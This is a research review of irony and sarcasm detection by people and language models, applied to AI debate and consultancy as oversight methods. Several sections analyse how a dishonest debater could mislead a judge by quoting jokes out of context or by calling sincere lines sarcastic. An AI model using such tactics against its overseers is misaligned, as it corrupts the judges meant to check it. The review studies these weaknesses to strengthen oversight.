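Wallace and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words, word pairs and punctuation in the comments. It found about half of the ironic comments, and just under a third of the comments it marked as ironic were ironic. The odds of a mistake were about 2.6 times higher when a student had asked for context, even after adjusting for whether the comment was ironic. The classifier therefore tended to have trouble with the same comments as the students, as one would expect if the words alone were not enough to identify irony. Because it was a word-counting program from 2014, its results don't show how well current models would do.

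### Recovering what the author meant

The students' final labels record perceived irony, or what readers took a comment to be. This may differ from intended irony, which only the commenter could confirm. To capture intent, Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to supply one sarcastic and three sincere tweets from their own past posts. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely. After quality checks, the dataset contained 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets.

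The explanations show what an outside reader would have to know to recognize the sarcasm. One user tweeted thanks to a novelist for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, then explained that the novelist had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch. The tweet doesn't mention the accusation, so a stranger could easily read it as sincere thanks.

Three outside annotators labelled each tweet in a test set of 459, and Oprea and Magdy compared the majority label with the tweet author's own. They chose annotators of the same gender and country to reduce cultural differences in what counts as sarcasm.

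| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Recall is the share of the truly sarcastic tweets that the annotators found, which is 61 out of 87, or 0.701. Precision is the share of the tweets they called sarcastic that really were, which is 61 out of 111, or 0.550. The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.550 × 0.701 ÷ (0.550 + 0.701) = 0.616.

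A perfect reader would have an F-score of 1. The F-score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a reader can't get a good score by calling everything sarcastic. It also doesn't count the 322 sincere tweets that the annotators correctly labeled as not sarcastic. Accuracy does count them, and the annotators' accuracy was higher, at 83%. But someone who answered "not sarcastic" every time would have been right 81% of the time.

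The annotators missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of what they called sarcastic was sincere. These error rates give an F-score of 0.616, which does not mean that people were right 61.6% of the time.

*Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result from a larger test. It used 1,400 English texts, including 200 that their writers had labelled as sarcastic. Five native speakers judged each text, after a screening test on obvious examples. Individual readers had an F-score of 0.523, and the majority vote had 0.613. The majority missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts and wrongly labelled 164 of the 1,200 sincere ones as sarcastic. It therefore made 203 mistakes, while someone who always answered "not sarcastic" would have made 200.

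Two texts that readers got wrong show why the wording may not help. Most readers took "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend" as sincere, but its author meant it sarcastically. They took "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" as sarcastic, but its author was pleased. A reader would need to know what the weather was like and what the news was.

People did much better when Abu Farha and colleagues showed them a sarcastic text beside its author's sincere rewrite and asked which was sarcastic. Individuals chose correctly 82% of the time, and the majority choice was correct 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike a debate judge looking at a single quote, these readers knew that exactly one of the texts was sarcastic and could compare two ways of saying the same thing.

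*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate over email. Because email lacks gestures, emphasis and intonation, readers understood emotion and tone less accurately than the writers expected. The last two experiments suggest that the cause was egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. Writers "hear" the intended tone in their heads and find it hard to imagine reading the words without it.

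The same thing could happen to an honest debater. A debater who has read the whole pump scene knows Mara is joking in "I'd trust my life to it", and may think the joke too obvious to explain. The debater could then spend the available words on another point and leave the judge to misread the line. The email experiments did not test this, because their writers were conveying their own meaning rather than someone else's. But the email writer and the debater both have context that makes the tone seem clear to them, and their readers lack it.

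### When readers do have the context

People still disagree about irony when they can read what came before, so missing context may not explain every mistake on a bare quote. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, built SARC, a corpus drawn from Reddit comments whose authors had added "/s", a common sign for sarcasm on the site. To measure human performance, they gave five people 100 pairs of replies, along with the whole preceding conversation. Both replies in a pair answered the same comment, and only one had carried the "/s".

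Individuals chose the sarcastic reply 81.6% of the time on average, and the majority vote was right 92.0% of the time. For comments from the politics forum, a subject all five knew well, individuals averaged 83.0% and the majority vote 85.0%. Khodak and colleagues suggest that a single reader may not know enough about every topic on Reddit, but that several readers together usually do. The evaluators could read the conversation, so the 81.6% figure does not measure how well people recognise sarcasm without context. Individuals were wrong roughly one time in five even with that context and only two replies to choose from.

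Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, found more disagreement when people judged one reply at a time. They used 10,003 pairs of posts from online arguments about subjects such as evolution and gun control. Five to seven paid annotators saw each reply with the post it answered and decided whether any part of the reply was sarcastic. Their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then collected 25 new judgements on each of 600 replies, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and agreement rose to 0.387. The 600 replies included 200 clear cases to test the annotators, most of whom got only about two thirds of these right.

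After the extra judgements, only about nine of the 600 replies still had no clear majority. Votes were close to even on "And this is a bad thing?", a reply to a post complaining that activists wanted to make homosexuality seem normal. The first six annotators all labelled it as not sarcastic, but about half of the next 25 thought it was. Swanson and colleagues suggest that the writer may have been ambiguous on purpose, in which case no amount of context would produce a single right answer.

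*The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) examines why people who know the context still misjudge whether a speaker is being sarcastic. It uses a corpus of 7,036 replies to described situations. Each speaker rated how sarcastic their reply was and how annoyed they felt, from 1 to 6, and four to six observers rated the same two things. In one situation, a friend asks about the plan for a date, and the speaker answers, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker gave this reply the highest rating for sarcasm, while the observers gave it the lowest. In another, a friend who once lived in Japan keeps explaining Japanese eating habits, and the speaker replies, "That's cool to hear!" The observers were sure this was sarcastic, but the speaker had meant it sincerely.

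Speakers and observers agreed more when the speaker was both annoyed and sarcastic, or neither. In these cases, observers who judged the annoyance correctly also tended to judge the sarcasm correctly. When annoyance and sarcasm did not match, recognising the annoyance no longer helped. Observers seem to infer sarcasm partly from how annoyed they think the speaker is. This works for a character who has just watched a pump fail three times, but less well for someone who is sarcastic for fun.

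### Exaggeration, understatement and metaphor

These figures mostly concern irony and sarcasm, and may not apply to other figurative language. A linguist sorted Oprea and Magdy's sarcastic tweets by type and found 64 overstatements and 12 understatements, but the researchers scored the annotators only on sarcasm as a whole. Two of the tweets fit the earlier suggestion that understatement is harder to recognise in isolation. One, an overstatement, said that the worst part of giving up cigarettes is meeting old classmates at a vape shop, and most readers know that giving up involves worse things. The other, an understatement, was "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while", about a gambler who had cashed in a bet early for 5,000 and so missed out on 295,000. Someone who read only the tweet could not have known about the larger sum.

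The closest evidence for hyperbole comes from the price experiments by Kao and colleagues. But the participants knew what the item was and had read the friend's question, so the experiments measured how people interpret exaggeration in a short scene rather than in a quote without context.

A success rate for understanding metaphors would be hard to interpret, because a metaphor can also be sarcastic. Katz (2002), in *Memory-based and on-line processing of metaphoric sarcasm*, gives the example "He certainly is Romeo to her Juliet". A reader can understand this as a claim about devotion without knowing whether the speaker is admiring or mocking the couple.

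### Why the rates differ between datasets

Part of the difference comes from who supplies the labels. Authors know what they meant, so their labels are the best available record of intention. Labels from other people record how readers understood the words, which depends on who the readers are. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Annotators from different countries disagreed more than annotators from the same country. Loakman and colleagues mention similar differences between generations and between nationalities that share a language.

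Hashtags such as #sarcasm are an easy but unreliable way to get authors' own labels. The tweet "#sarcasm annoys me!", for example, is about sarcasm but isn't sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older dataset in which human annotators had read tweets with the hashtags removed. The annotators had labelled 58% of the tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag as not sarcastic. Some of these tweets may never have been sarcastic. In others, the author may have added the hashtag because readers would not have understood the joke without it. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm had such a hashtag, so a dataset built from hashtags may contain an unusual kind of sarcasm.

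Reddit's "/s" has a similar problem. About 0.25% of the comments in SARC carry it. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 comments without it and found that 2% were clearly sarcastic. If that small sample is typical, unmarked sarcasm is about eight times as common as marked sarcasm, even among people who know the convention. People often leave the "/s" out when they think the sarcasm is obvious, so marked comments may be harder to recognize than the average sarcastic comment once the "/s" is removed.

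Estimates of how common irony is vary just as widely. In *Can Cognitive Scientists Help Computers Recognize Irony?*, Wallace and Kertz (2014) give a preliminary estimate that 10–15% of Reddit comments contain some irony, about 40 to 60 times the share of SARC comments that carry the "/s". Their estimate covers all irony that readers noticed, while the SARC figure covers only sarcasm that commenters chose to mark.

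The share of sarcastic items in a test also changes the F-score, even when readers are equally good at detecting sarcasm. In Abu Farha and colleagues' test, the majority vote correctly identified 80.5% of the sarcastic texts and mislabelled 13.7% of the sincere ones as sarcastic. The next table keeps these two rates fixed and varies only the share of sarcastic texts.

| Share of texts that are sarcastic | Share of "sarcastic" labels that are right | F-score |
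|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85% | 0.83 |
| 1 in 7, as in the test | 50% | 0.61 |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 0.10 |

When sarcasm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate means that far more sincere remarks than sarcastic ones are labelled sarcastic. Readers who met little sarcasm would probably become less suspicious, so their error rates would not stay exactly the same. Still, an F-score from a balanced test is not comparable to one from a realistic sample.

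How hard sarcasm is to detect also depends on the sincere text it is compared with. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) compared sarcastic tweets with tweets that had hashtags such as #happy or #angry. The paper notes that telling these apart is considerably harder than telling sarcasm from neutral statements, because sarcastic and emotional tweets use many of the same words. A reader can easily tell a sarcastic "I just love Mondays" from a train timetable, but not from a sincere remark by someone looking forward to Monday.

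### Why none of these is a judge's error rate

The annotators' task differed from a debate judge's in some ways that raise the error rate and others that lower it, so none of these figures, such as the 30% of sarcastic tweets that annotators missed, can be taken as the chance that a figurative quote will fool a judge.

Most annotators knew they were looking for sarcasm or irony and had to consider it for every item. A judge trying to find out whether Mara trusted the pump may never ask whether she was joking. Judges would therefore probably miss more irony than annotators, but also mistake fewer sincere statements for irony.

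The researchers who collected the items also weren't trying to mislead the annotators. A dishonest debater, by contrast, can search a whole story for the line that best supports the wrong answer. Even if only one sentence in a hundred is ironic, ironic sentences may make up a large share of the quotes offered for false answers, because sincere sentences are less likely to support a false answer. The debater can also choose a joke that is especially hard to recognise and cut the cues around it, whereas the annotators usually saw whole tweets or comments.

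However, a debate judge also hears from an opponent, while the annotators had nobody to tell them that the novelist at the book signing had been rude. Their position is closer to that of a judge in consultancy.

Michael and colleagues' questions also had clear answers, unlike many items in these datasets. Those answers would rarely depend on a line as ambiguous as "And this is a bad thing?", because people who read the whole story would then have disagreed about the answer. Swanson and colleagues and Jang and Frassinelli found disagreement even among people who had the context, but such disagreement may therefore matter less in these debates than it does online. A misread quote also does no harm if the judge has better evidence from elsewhere in the story.

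False alarms give a dishonest debater a second way to mislead. Suppose the pump has never failed and Mara means what she says. The honest debater quotes "I'd trust my life to it", and the dishonest one replies that she was obviously being sarcastic. The judge cannot rule this out from the words alone. In Wallace and colleagues' log, people dropped half of their provisional "ironic" labels after looking at the context, so people can suspect irony where there is none even without encouragement. A judge who has learned to be wary of figurative quotes might be easier to fool in this way.

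## How well language models detect figurative meaning without the surrounding text

A language model acting as a debate judge faces much the same task as the annotators, because it has to decide from a few quoted words whether a character is joking. Recent studies seem to contradict each other on how well models do this, with some reporting near-perfect scores and others reporting results no better than guessing. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers gave the models to read.

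### Near-perfect scores and guesswork

In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) tested models on machine-written sarcasm and on sarcasm from real people. The models detected the machine-written kind almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on human speech. The researchers examined the models' internal representations, measured how predictable the texts were, and ran interventions to see what caused the answers. They concluded that the models had learned to rely on statistical patterns in generated text rather than on the cues that make a remark ironic.

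A high score on generated examples is therefore weak evidence that a judge will recognize a human author's jokes in a debate over a published story.

Classifiers can also use text length as a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) finds that sarcasm and fake-news classifiers in three languages did this. Researchers usually train a classifier on 80% of a dataset and test it on the other 20%. This doesn't reveal the problem, because if sarcastic texts are shorter in one part, they are shorter in the other too. The paper recommends also testing on a different dataset and checking whether accuracy holds up when length doesn't help predict the label.

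Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, in *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, got much better results by giving the models a short story. They used 56 stories, each in two versions that end with the same remark. The events make the remark sincere in one version and sarcastic in the other. Some pairs differ by only one word, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly". The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), its reasoning model o3 (2025) and a group of people about the events of the story and what the remark meant.

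| | Correct about the story | Correct about the remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| o3 | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| People | 94.2% | 91.5% |

o3 did slightly better than the people, but Tamás and colleagues warn against concluding that it understands sarcasm better, because they had few participants and none were native speakers.

Both versions end in the same remark, so the remark alone can't show which version it came from. A model that saw only the remark would give the same answer for both and be right about one of them. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions would be 50%, so o3 must have used the story to reach 93%.

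Context may also explain part of the gap between this study and the one by Mahato and colleagues, but the two used different kinds of text. In a story written for a test, a single fact a few lines away usually shows whether the closing remark is sincere, which is seldom the case in real conversation.

GPT-4 also answered more open questions correctly (89.3%) than closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions (84.8%). According to Tamás and colleagues, closed questions encouraged literal readings. A debate judge also chooses between fixed answers, so "Did Mara trust the pump?" may be harder for a model than "What did Mara mean?", although in a debate the judge also hears an argument for each side.

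### The same words with and without context

Researchers can also measure what context adds by asking about the same idiom with and without a sentence around it. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues asked models to choose an idiom's meaning from five options. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. With no surrounding text, GPT-4o scored 91.1% in English and 71.8% in Turkish. Adding an example sentence raised accuracy for every model in every language.

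Models can interpret many idioms without context because they have memorised them. Kim and colleagues counted an idiom as memorised if a model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96.4% of the English idioms it had memorised and 90.4% of the others. The gap was wider in Turkish, where it was right for 85.9% of memorised idioms and 72.4% of the others. Memory is much less useful for irony, because a dictionary can explain "kick the bucket", but "I'd trust my life to it" expresses distrust only in a scene like Mara's.

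Even a familiar idiom such as "kick the bucket" is sometimes meant literally. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, built a test in which models had to use the context to tell the two uses apart. The models often failed, so a model may have the necessary context and not use it. They did better on sentences to which they assigned a higher probability.

Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) found in *MuSaG* that models were worse at detecting sarcasm when given up to 15 seconds of what came before a statement. They collected 214 statements from German television shows, 120 of them sarcastic. From the transcript alone, without this context, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 83.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7 on macro F1, the average of the F-scores for the sarcastic and the sincere statements. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing gets about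 52.

This doesn't show that context is useless for recognising sarcasm. The annotators had labelled each statement from its own clip, so a model could match their labels without the earlier material. The extra text may have been a distraction. The statements were also longer than many debate quotes, at 23 words on average, and the researchers had picked ones that seemed either likely to be sarcastic or clearly sincere.

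In one example that Qwen3-8B got wrong, a presenter describes a quarrel between the German politicians Markus Söder and Daniel Günther and says that Söder replied seriously and without getting personal. The human annotators recognised this as sarcasm, but the model labelled it sincere. In a debate about whether Söder had been polite, the sentence would look like direct evidence that he had.

### Scores on isolated tweets and forum posts

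*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison on isolated text, testing eleven large language models on six datasets of tweets and forum posts. The basic prompt contained a text and an instruction to label it as sarcastic or not. For comparison, the researchers trained smaller language models, including RoBERTa, on labelled examples.

GPT-4 Turbo scored a macro F1 of 78.7 on posts from online arguments and 76.5 on tweets collected through hashtags such as #irony. RoBERTa scored 69.9 and 72.0 on the same data. But over the six datasets as a whole, the trained models did better than the large ones. The large models had particular trouble with the texts in Abu Farha and colleagues' test, which human readers had also found hard.

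A model trained on a dataset learns what counts as sarcasm there, but it may also learn shortcuts such as relying on length. If so, RoBERTa's advantage would shrink on unfamiliar material, such as a new story from which a judge has no labelled examples.

Later studies of the same kinds of data give little evidence about whether models have improved since then. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, used the hashtag tweets again, but tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) used Reddit comments from SARC. GPT-4 was 70% accurate without special training, while the much smaller Llama-2-13b reached 83% after training on such comments. The paper also found that performance could fall from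 one release of a model to the next, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, often improves its mathematics but seemed to help less with detecting sarcasm. Zhang and colleagues got better results by showing the models a few labelled examples and asking for an immediate answer. They suggest that people recognise sarcasm intuitively and all at once, in which case step-by-step logic would be the wrong method.

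Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tested this idea with four prompting methods, some sequential and some not. The 2024 version of the paper describes the three steps of one sequential method, chain of contradiction. The model first identifies the sentence's surface sentiment. It then uses common sense and the sentence's style and punctuation to work out what the sentence really means. Finally, it labels the sentence sarcastic if the two conflict.

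Chain of contradiction and a related method called graph of cues worked best with more advanced models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, improving results by 3.5%. Smaller models gained far more from a method called tensor of cues, which raised the F-score by 29.7% over the best alternative. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore help models detect sarcasm, but it helped the stronger models only slightly.

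The pump line shows why the benefit might be limited for a bare quote. The first step is easy, since "I'd trust my life to it" is strong praise. The second step requires the model to detect that Mara doesn't mean it, which can't be determined from the words alone. If the model treats the praise as sincere, it will find no contradiction and label the line as not sarcastic. The method could also mistake a lie for sarcasm, because a liar's praise also conflicts with their real opinion.

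The best prompt also varies between models of similar size. In tests by Schmitt and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's irony detection by up to 46%, while GPT-4o-mini did best with a few examples in the prompt. Reasoning models such as o3 write out intermediate steps by default, which may partly explain why o3 did so well on the paired stories, but in that test it also had the relevant facts.

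### Sincere sentences labelled as sarcastic

Models also mistake sincere statements for sarcasm. In the German television data, a speaker said that the country's authorities currently use around 10,000 different software products, and added that this was no joke. The human annotators took the statement as sincere, but Qwen3-8B labelled it sarcastic. The model may have treated the claim as insincere because it was surprising. The same mistake could occur with fiction, which contains many surprising claims that are true within the story.

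An emphatic delivery can also lead models to mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested models that process speech in English and Mandarin Chinese. When the models had access to the speaker's tone of voice, they labelled more sincere remarks as sarcastic but detected no more of the real sarcasm. Their errors followed a stereotype of expressive speech, with raised pitch and irregular pauses. Changing only those two features raised the share of sincere remarks labelled as sarcastic to as high as 60%, although neither feature matched how sarcastic speakers in the recordings sounded. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same pattern.

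Written quotes have no pitch, but they can have exclamation marks, capitals and words like "absolutely". The speech experiments did not test whether models react to these similarly to pitch. If they do, a dishonest debater could more easily pass off heartfelt praise as sarcasm.

### Exaggeration and other figures

In the price experiments by Kao and colleagues, people judged buyers who exaggerated to be more annoyed. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) repeated this test with language models.

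GPT-4o-mini estimated mostly similar levels of annoyance for exaggerated and accurate prices, and its estimates were generally too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished the two better but also overestimated annoyance. Claude reversed the human pattern, estimating too little annoyance for exaggerated prices and too much for accurate ones. A judge with this weakness would miss how strongly the speaker feels, which is the one thing an exaggerated quote is good evidence of.

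All of these are older models, and larger ones tend to do better at the simpler task of spotting a figure of speech, which is only a first step towards interpreting it. *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction* (2025) tested Llama models of several sizes on four datasets and found that the larger ones were better at detecting both hyperbole and metaphor.

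Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured detection and interpretation separately in *Drivel-ology*. They collected more than 1,200 short texts that look absurd but make a point, such as "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." DeepSeek-V3 was best at distinguishing such texts from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense, with 81.7% accuracy. The models also had to choose the right explanation of each text from a list. When the researchers added "none of the above" to the options, every model's accuracy dropped steeply, and the best model, Qwen3-8B, scored only 26.8%.

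### Satire, and jokes that reach a model as a source

Satire ridicules real people and events, often through irony and exaggeration. Some of the few recent scores for leading models on isolated sentences come from tests of satire. In October 2026, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues showed models single sentences from Romanian satirical and regular news, with all names replaced by placeholders (*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*). They also made versions with some words in English, German, French or Italian, and had people check a sample of these. The table gives the macro F1 scores. On an evenly split test, random guessing would score about 50.

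| Model | Original Romanian | Checked mixed-language sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | not tested | 55.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | 59.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 78.3 | 72.6 |

GPT-6 Astra and the two Sol models did no better than GPT-5 or the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. This suggests that missing context, rather than a lack of general ability, may limit their scores. But training raised Gemma's score by about 11 points on the mixed-language sample, so the sentences must contain some usable clues, whether signs of satire or shortcuts.

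The scores in the last column probably understate how well the strongest models would do on ordinary text. The 391 sentences in the mixed-language sample are all variants of 50 originals, so one difficult original could count several times. The inserted foreign words are also unlike anything in a normal story.

Some models made far more errors in one direction than the other. Gemma 3 27B labelled 76.3% of the regular news sentences as satire in the original Romanian, and up to 97.9% when random words were in another language. GPT-5 mini mislabelled only 26% to 30% of the mixed-language regular news sentences, and lost accuracy mainly by missing more of the satire. Reasoning prompts had mixed effects here too. In the original Romanian, they raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 63.3 to 68.0 but lowered that of a Romanian version of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.6 to 50.4. Smădu and colleagues found that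 the Llama model's written reasoning often treated colloquial phrases as signs of satire.

Strong models explain satire very well when they can read the whole article and know that it is satirical. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to identify the target of a satirical article, meaning the real event or person behind it, and explain how the satire worked. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.48 out of 5 for the target and 4.98 for the explanation on 100 Australian articles. Four small open models scored between 1.68 and 2.28 for the target on articles from Australia and the United States, often because they restated invented events as fact. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, and human graders agreed only weakly with one another about the explanations. The task also measures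 how well a model explains satire after being told that it is satire, and a debate judge may get no such warning.

Soon after Google released AI Overviews, which uses its Gemini model to summarise search results, the system advised people to add glue to their pizza and to eat rocks. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman's *The SMeL Test* (2025), the advice apparently came from facetious Reddit posts and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, which Gemini had taken literally. Checking the quotes against their sources would not have caught the mistake, because the words were on those pages. In July 2025, AI Overviews were still disabled for those searches.

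The SMeL Test measures how well models disregard unreliable sources, whether or not those sources contain jokes. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, fan fiction, Reddit posts and other sources. They gave each document a web address for its supposed source and prompted the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models used the unreliable information or otherwise failed to give the right answer.

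| Task | Unreliable source | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from this source alone | Fan fiction | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose between it and an encyclopedia | Fan fiction | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Choose between it and an encyclopedia | Reddit | 27.7% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Summarise, leaving it out | Fan fiction | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |
| Summarise, leaving it out | Reddit | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.3% |

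o3 almost always repeated a figure from fan fiction when it had no other relevant source, but it rarely preferred the fan fiction to an encyclopedia that contradicted it. The tasks are not strictly comparable, because the right response to the first is "I don't know" and the second has a correct figure. Even so, the difference suggests that an opposing debater with a contradictory quote could help a model judge a good deal. Consultancy is closer to the first task.

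A warning that a source is unreliable may not stop a model from using it. When asked directly, all the models could identify the more trustworthy sources, but they did not always act on this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning once described fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme from the fan fiction. A judge could similarly acknowledge that Mara might be joking and still count her words as evidence that she trusted the pump.

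Satire can also mislead a model when the prompt doesn't include it, because the model may have read it during training. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) drew some of its questions from satirical websites and ironic forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A misleading answer named Italy, credited the news to *Le Monde*, and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

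Le Jeune and colleagues also found that asking for a short answer significantly affected 11 of the 17 models they tested, making them up to 20% worse at resisting misinformation. They suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. A model judge that must reply with only its chosen answer could have the same difficulty, unless it can reason at length before replying.

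## What debate experiments show about misleading quotes

No debate experiment seems to have measured figurative quotes separately. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, who ran the two main studies of debates about hidden stories, both sorted their judges' mistakes by cause, but neither included a category for irony, exaggeration or metaphor. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) comes close by testing deliberate attempts to exploit judges' biases in debates about who committed a crime in a story, but those attempts target general biases in judgement, not literal readings of figurative lines.

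The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of overall accuracy, the recorded causes of wrong verdicts, and a few published transcripts in which someone quoted a joke, a pretext or a figure of speech.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and collected 413 debates and consultancies. All the judges were human, and the debaters and consultants were either people or GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to argue and had both people and models judge. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

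| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without any transcript, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time and their model judges 48%, where guessing would give 50%.

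Human judges were wrong in 16% of the debates between people and 12% of the debates between GPT-4 Turbo models, so figurative quotes cannot have caused wrong verdicts in a larger share of debates than that. These rates are little guide to how often such a quote misleads judges when one appears. If one question in 20 depended on a figurative line and judges got all of those questions wrong, overall accuracy would fall by no more than five percentage points.

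The choice of questions also matters. Michael and colleagues left out questions that earlier readers had marked as needing only one or two sentences of context, because a single quote might settle them. They would probably have left out "Did Mara trust the pump?" But both studies used questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story. Hasty readers are likely to take remarks at face value, so the surface reading might be wrong for unusually many of these questions, though nobody has counted how many.

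In consultancy, no opponent can put a line back into its context, and dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Their judges saw more of the story than debate judges did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%. For a story of average length, that is about 1,600 characters compared with 970. The debate judges did better with less text, probably because an opponent had helped to choose it.

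Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quote to support it. This helps an honest debater, but it can hurt one who overlooks a joke. If a dishonest debater quotes a joke such as "I'd trust my life to it" and the honest debater doesn't respond, the judge may reasonably conclude that both sides accept the literal reading.

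When GPT-4 was the debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to how they would do. Khan and colleagues also found that as debaters became more persuasive, verdicts became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Greater skill should help a dishonest debater find a misleading line and an honest debater find the passage that explains it. The honest side gained more overall in these stories, but the dishonest side could still have gained more when the quoted line was a joke.

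Khan and colleagues tried two ways to make human verdicts more reliable. When they discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. When they combined several judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 95–98%. Neither method is sure to catch a figurative quote. In the earlier calculation, a judge who saw only Mara's remark was 75% sure of the wrong answer, which is just enough to pass the filter. Combining verdicts cancels mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but if a line sounds sincere to everybody, most judges will make the same mistake.

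Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from the same collection, and neither significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues explain that these judges could look through the full story for 90 seconds, could not question the debaters, and saw at most one refutation. The judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments. They could also, in principle, find a suspicious quote and read the lines around it, which no judge in the later studies could do. The null results are therefore weak evidence about judges who have only quotes, though they show that adding a debate does not automatically help.

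### Where a misread joke would appear among the recorded errors

Both teams read the wrong verdicts and labelled their causes. The next table combines the categories most relevant to misleading quotes. One verdict could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%. A dash means the study did not report the category or the category did not apply.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael: debates | Michael: consultancies | Khan: debates | Khan: consultancies |
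|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose or used evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | – | – | 26% | 5% |
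| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

Researchers could classify a misread ironic quote under almost any of these headings. Suppose a judge wrongly decides that Mara trusted the pump. If the honest debater never quoted the three breakdowns, the researchers would record poor use of evidence. If the debater did quote them and the judge ignored them, they would record an inattentive judge. If the dishonest debater relied on the assumption that people mean what they say, the error might count as a false intuition. Each label would be accurate, but the table's readers wouldn't know that the quote was ironic.

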